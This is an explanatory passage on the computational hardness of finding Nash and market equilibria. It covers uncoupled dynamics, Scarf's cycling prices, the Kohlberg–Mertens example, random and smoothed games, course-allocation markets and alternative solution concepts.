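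The cryptographic evidence for hardness extends to UEOPL, so a problem can be hard even if its solution is unique. Under the same kind of assumptions, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues proved that finding Tarski fixed points is hard when the map is given by a circuit. The problems in UEOPL probably do not all reduce to finding the fixed point of a contraction, because if they did, Soleymani and Farina's algorithm would break the underlying cryptography in quasi-polynomial time.

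Mean-payoff games are another reason to give little weight to a long record of failure, since researchers failed for more than forty years to find a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

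## What the hardness results imply for real markets and players

Economists use equilibria to predict how people will behave, and such a prediction is hard to believe if even a computer cannot find the equilibrium. Kamal Jain, a computer scientist, summed this up in a remark that *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) quotes: "if your laptop cannot find it then neither can the market". The argument has three premises:

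- An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if people reach it.
- Reaching it is a computation, which a computer could imitate.
- No feasible computation finds an equilibrium in every game or market.

If these assumptions are true, there are games and markets in which people will not reach an equilibrium within any realistic time. The argument does not identify them or show that they are common. Even when a computer can find an equilibrium quickly, people may never reach it.

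### From a prediction to a computation

Daskalakis and colleagues argue that an equilibrium must be efficiently computable to be a credible prediction. If the fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find it, they consider it "ludicrous" to expect people to find it. Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM that the existence of games whose equilibria are so hard to compute undermines the widespread use of Nash equilibrium to predict what will happen in a game. Poker provides a little evidence for this view. According to MIT News, professionals tend to play the two-player game much as they would in its calculated equilibria, but they do not seem to have found an equilibrium of three-player poker, which is far harder to calculate.

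Roughgarden argues that the limits on algorithms also apply to crowds of people, because a computer could in principle imitate one person's decisions, at least approximately, in a polynomial number of steps. It could then imitate polynomially many people who interact polynomially many times by working through their decisions one after another. Adding people also helps little against exponential growth. A billion traders who each checked a billion strings a second for a century would cover less than 1 per cent of the strings in the 100-bit END-OF-LINE instance described earlier.

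The claim that no feasible computation finds every equilibrium depends on the conjecture that PPAD contains hard problems. But Roughgarden reports that economists usually object first that interesting games have more structure than the ones in hardness proofs.

### Prices that circle an equilibrium

Economists knew long before the hardness results that a market may fail to reach equilibrium. In 1960 Herbert Scarf described an economy with three goods and three traders. Each trader owns one unit of one good and wants equal amounts of that good and the next, where good 1 comes after good 3. The first trader has an income of p₁ and buys p₁/(p₁ + p₂) units each of goods 1 and 2. The third buys p₃/(p₁ + p₃) units each of goods 3 and 1. The excess demand for good 1 is therefore

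z₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) + p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − 1,

and the formulas for the other goods have the same form. The only equilibrium is at equal prices.

Suppose that each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good. The sum p₁² + p₂² + p₃² then stays constant by Walras's law. The product p₁p₂p₃ grows at a relative rate of z₁/p₁ + z₂/p₂ + z₃/p₃. Rearranging the formula above gives

z₁/p₁ = 1/(p₁ + p₂) − 1/(p₁ + p₃).

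The three terms of this kind cancel, so the product stays constant too. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal. Prices that start unequal have a smaller product, so they can never become equal and instead circle the equilibrium forever. If the prices start at (1, 1, 2), for example, the sum of squares stays at 6 and the product at 2, while three equal prices with the same sum of squares would have a product of about 2.83.

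The difficulty here arises because each price responds only to its own market and because the goods are complements, so the convergence result for gross substitutes does not apply. Computational hardness is not the cause, since it is easy to see that equal prices clear the market.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

Players in a game may similarly lack information about each other's payoffs. An adjustment rule is uncoupled if each player's next move depends on everyone's current strategies and her own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind always leads to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. The proof does not assume that players are rational or try to improve their payoffs.

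One of their proofs uses a game in which each of three players has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player, with player 1 coming after player 3. Each gets 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and in the only equilibrium all three choose each action with probability 1/2. If player 3 instead gets 1.1 for one of her two kinds of mismatch, player 1 must choose his first action with probability 0.524 to keep her indifferent between her actions, while players 2 and 3 still choose each action with probability 1/2.

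A rule that leads to equilibrium must keep all players at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) in the changed game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so the rule must also keep Player 1 at 0.524 in the original game, although their equilibrium probability there is 0.5. The same holds for all three players and for any small deviation, so no player corrects their own deviation while the others are at equilibrium.

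To first order, the volume of a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium changes at a rate equal to the sum of three terms, one for each player. Each term measures how strongly that player's own deviation corrects or reinforces itself. All three terms are zero, so the volume stays the same. If every nearby point moved towards the equilibrium at an exponential rate under the rule, as Hart and Mas-Colell require, the volume would shrink.

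This affects a common defence of Nash equilibrium. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that rational players are in equilibrium if each knows her own payoffs and what the others will play. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, but it cannot guarantee that players reach an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell also cite a parallel result for markets by Donald Saari and Carl Simon, who showed that no price rule converges in general if it adjusts each good's price without regard to conditions in the other markets.

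Players can do better if they have some memory and sometimes act at random. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, gave a simple rule for games that have a pure equilibrium:

1. If everyone has repeated their action from the round before, and your action is a best reply to the others, play it again.
2. Otherwise, choose one of your actions uniformly at random.

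Sooner or later, the players all choose a pure equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and they then repeat it forever. With longer memories, a similar rule makes the long-run frequencies of the players' actions form an approximate mixed equilibrium.

But these rules amount to exhaustive search. With 20 players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the players have to land on that equilibrium, one of 2²⁰ combinations, twice in a row. This takes about 2⁴⁰ rounds on average, or 35,000 years at one round per second. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour later proved that the time every uncoupled procedure needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of players, and the earlier communication bounds show a similar problem for two players with many actions. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium*, the economist Roger Myerson concluded from such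 results that economists cannot assume players will reach a Nash equilibrium unless the economists can say what is special about the game.

### Whether any rule works in every game

Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove asked what happens if the rule may depend on everyone's payoffs and use unlimited computing power. They proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that some games still defeat every continuous rule without memory or randomness. Their main example is a game by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

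| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

A profile is an equilibrium of this game exactly when it gives probability zero to Top with Centre, Middle with Left, and Bottom with Right. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop of six line segments. The loop runs from (Top, Left) through (Top, Right), (Middle, Right), (Middle, Centre), (Bottom, Centre) and (Bottom, Left) back to the start.

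The proof uses a topological tool called the Conley index, but the idea is simple. Suppose a rule drew all profiles into a thin band around the loop and kept them there. The set of all profiles has no holes, so we can shrink the loop to a point inside it. Running the rule for long enough on every stage of the shrinking would move all the stages into the band. This would shrink a loop that goes round the band to a point without leaving the band, which is impossible because the band has a hole in the middle. So some starting points must lead somewhere else.

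For approximate equilibria, the failure also occurs in some games without such exact ties. If we change this game's payoffs slightly in any direction, every rule still fails to converge to the ε-approximate equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09.

The later paper *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), the current version of the February paper on convergent dynamics, limits what we can conclude from the exact version of the theorem. It points out that the theorem depends on a demanding definition of convergence, in which the whole loop has to attract nearby play. If play only has to end at some equilibrium, a trivial rule works in every game: choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. Players then move away from the other equilibria on the loop, which the theorem does not allow.

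Nobody could follow this rule without already knowing an equilibrium. More precisely, Biggar and colleagues show that computing a single step of the rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium itself. One step gives a direction, so the equilibrium must lie on a known line. Along that line, the equilibrium conditions for two players become quadratic inequalities in one variable, which a computer can solve by sorting the roots. If every step were easy to compute, P would therefore equal PPAD.

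Their second rule is for nondegenerate games, which always have an odd number of equilibria. The rule divides the set of profiles into regions, each with one equilibrium. If there is only one region, players head straight for its equilibrium. If there are several, the rule bends the paths slightly so that the directions match where regions meet. An efficient version of this rule would give a quick test of whether a game has only one equilibrium. We could pick a random profile, compute the direction of movement, and check whether the line in that direction contains an equilibrium. If it does, that equilibrium is almost certainly the only one. Deciding whether a game has a single equilibrium is NP-hard, so an efficient version of the rule would make NP equal to RP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with one-sided error.

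Neither result covers every possible rule. Under the conjecture mentioned earlier, any convergent rule with easily computed steps would make P equal to PPAD, even if play took exponentially many steps to converge. For rules in general, Biggar and colleagues have proved only that CLS would equal PPAD, and only if the rule comes with an easily computed potential. They also show why the conjecture will be hard to prove. Suppose a prover tries to compute an equilibrium by asking where a supposedly convergent rule leads from any profile. An opponent can answer with tiny steps of a well-known rule, which the prover could have computed alone, and can later extend those answers to a rule that does converge. If P differs from PPAD, the answers therefore do not help the prover, and a proof has to use details of how the rule works.

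We do not need this conjecture for predictions over a realistic period. A rule whose steps are easy to compute and that always reached equilibrium after polynomially many steps would be a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Typical games and contrived ones

The game theorist Ehud Kalai replied to the hardness proof in *Technical Perspective*, a commentary printed alongside a summary of the proof. He accepted that the message could be "devastating" for users of Nash equilibrium, but noted that the proof lets an adversary choose the most difficult game for each algorithm. A game designed to defeat an algorithm is unlikely to occur naturally. He compared this to the simplex algorithm, which is slow on some artificial inputs but works well in practice.

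Results on random games support his view. Suppose two players have n actions each and all payoffs are independent random numbers. Any one combination of actions is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², since each player's action must be the best of n replies to the other's. There are n² combinations, so the average game has one pure equilibrium. For large n, the number of pure equilibria roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so about 63 per cent of games have at least one. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that nearly all large random games have an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions, and that a simple algorithm finds an equilibrium in polynomial time with high probability.

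Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham based a general method on the same idea. Their program tries small sets of actions first, starting with sets of similar size for both players, and skips sets that contain clearly inferior actions. They tested it on two-player games with 300 actions per player, drawn from more than twenty families that economists and computer scientists study, and it generally compared well with Lemke–Howson. A game of this size has 90,000 pairs of single actions and about two billion pairs of two-action sets, but more than 10¹⁸⁰ pairs of sets in total, so the method depends on equilibria that use few actions being common.

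But a random game is a poor model of a real one. Roughgarden points out that, under the most popular definitions, a random game has probability zero of belonging to many of the structured classes people want to study. For example, a game with independent random payoffs is almost never zero-sum, because the payoffs would have to add up to zero in every cell.

Smoothed analysis is a compromise between random and worst-case games, in which an adversary chooses the game and random noise then changes every payoff a little. The result of Chen, Deng and Teng described earlier implies that equilibria remain hard to find if the noise shrinks as the game grows. In 2020 Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Aviad Rubinstein proved that the problem is PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even when the noise has a fixed size compared with the payoffs. Their construction includes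 a random zero-sum game whose equilibria spread probability over many actions, so an algorithm cannot find them by trying small sets of actions. The hardness therefore does not depend on the payoffs having exact values. Hard games could still be rare in economic life, because the adversary chooses the game before the noise is added.

Players may fail to learn the equilibrium of a random game even when a computer can find it quickly. INET Oxford's *when does one of the central ideas in economics work* describes research on players who adjust their strategies as they gain experience. When a game is complicated and the players' incentives do not line up, their strategies usually keep changing chaotically instead of settling down.

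### Equilibria that computers find in practice

Some business schools assign course places through an artificial market. Each student gets nearly the same budget of artificial money and receives the best schedule it can buy, and software searches for prices at which demand for each course roughly matches the number of seats. Eric Budish proved that such prices always exist if budgets may differ slightly and a small mismatch between demand and seats is allowed. In *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium*, Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013) proved that finding these prices is PPAD-complete, and that finding a better approximation than Budish guaranteed is NP-complete.

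Real instances have nevertheless proved manageable. An earlier heuristic found acceptable allocations but needed about a day of intensive computing. By 2023, the algorithm in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* solved the largest and hardest real problems available in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. The paper reverses Jain's remark and suggests that laptops may be able to find many more market equilibria, or that Walras's simple price adjustments may usually come close to one in real markets.

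The timings support the first suggestion better than the second. A business school computes the prices centrally and imposes the allocation, so the students do not have to find the equilibrium themselves. Worst-case hardness also matters less here, because the school can test the software on its own data before relying on it.

Applied economists have long used general-equilibrium models to estimate the effects of taxes and trade agreements, and they routinely solve models with thousands of equations. Scarf's path-following algorithm helped to start this work in the 1960s, but modellers now mostly use faster relatives of Newton's method. Their task is easier than solving an arbitrary market because they usually choose the parameters so that the data for some base year already form an equilibrium, then look for a new equilibrium near it after a change in policy. Many models also treat all the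 households in a country as a single household, so prices redistribute income among far fewer agents than in the markets built for hardness proofs.

### What to predict instead

Roughgarden sees the hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium as a reason to prefer more tractable concepts in some settings, but not to discard Nash equilibrium altogether. The smallest change is to predict an approximate equilibrium. How much this helps depends on the game. In some congestion games with n players and two options each, players who keep switching to better options need a number of switches exponential in n to reach an exact equilibrium, no matter who moves first. Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair proved that if all players have the same options and delays do not rise too abruptly, players can reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time by switching only when it cuts their delay by at least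 a fixed percentage. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved that when players' options differ, finding even an approximate pure equilibrium is PLS-hard.

Economists can answer Jain's argument for a particular market or game by restricting the model. They name the property that makes the equilibrium reachable and prove that this property is enough. Hart and Mas-Colell list several families of games in which uncoupled rules converge, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies. Knowing that a game belongs to such a family can supply the missing information about other players' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's.

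Correlated equilibrium needs no such restriction in games with explicit payoff tables, because simple uncoupled rules lead to it in all of them. In one rule by Hart and Mas-Colell, a player considers how much more she would have earned if she had played some other action every time she played her latest one. The larger this regret, the more likely she is to switch. If everyone follows this rule, the long-run frequencies of their joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria without a mediator. Hart and Mas-Colell half seriously suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", which says that either the equilibrium concept or the process leading to it must involve coordination. Convergence to this set is a weaker prediction than a Nash equilibrium, however, because a game can have many correlated equilibria and the frequencies may keep moving among them.

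Other researchers would predict the path of play instead of a resting point. Biggar and colleagues favour the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how much more it earns than the player's average. They propose defining the meaning of a game as a function that takes a distribution of starting points and returns the distribution of places where play ends up, which may be cycles. In the stag hunt from earlier, suppose both hunters start with the same probability of hunting the stag, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They end up hunting the stag together if that probability is above 1/8 and hunting hares if it is below, so the prediction is the stag with probability 7/8 and hares with probability 1/8. Nash's definition gives three equilibria and no way to choose between them.

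For markets, Robert Axtell made a similar proposal in a 2005 paper whose abstract appears in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. He argued that general equilibrium is an implausible description of markets because prices are so hard to compute centrally, and he replaced the central auctioneer with small groups of people who meet and trade. This process always settles down, but the same goods can sell at different prices along the way, trading changes the distribution of wealth, and the final allocation depends on who met whom. Economists who used this model would have to give up the single set of prices that makes equilibrium theory convenient and study how trades happen.
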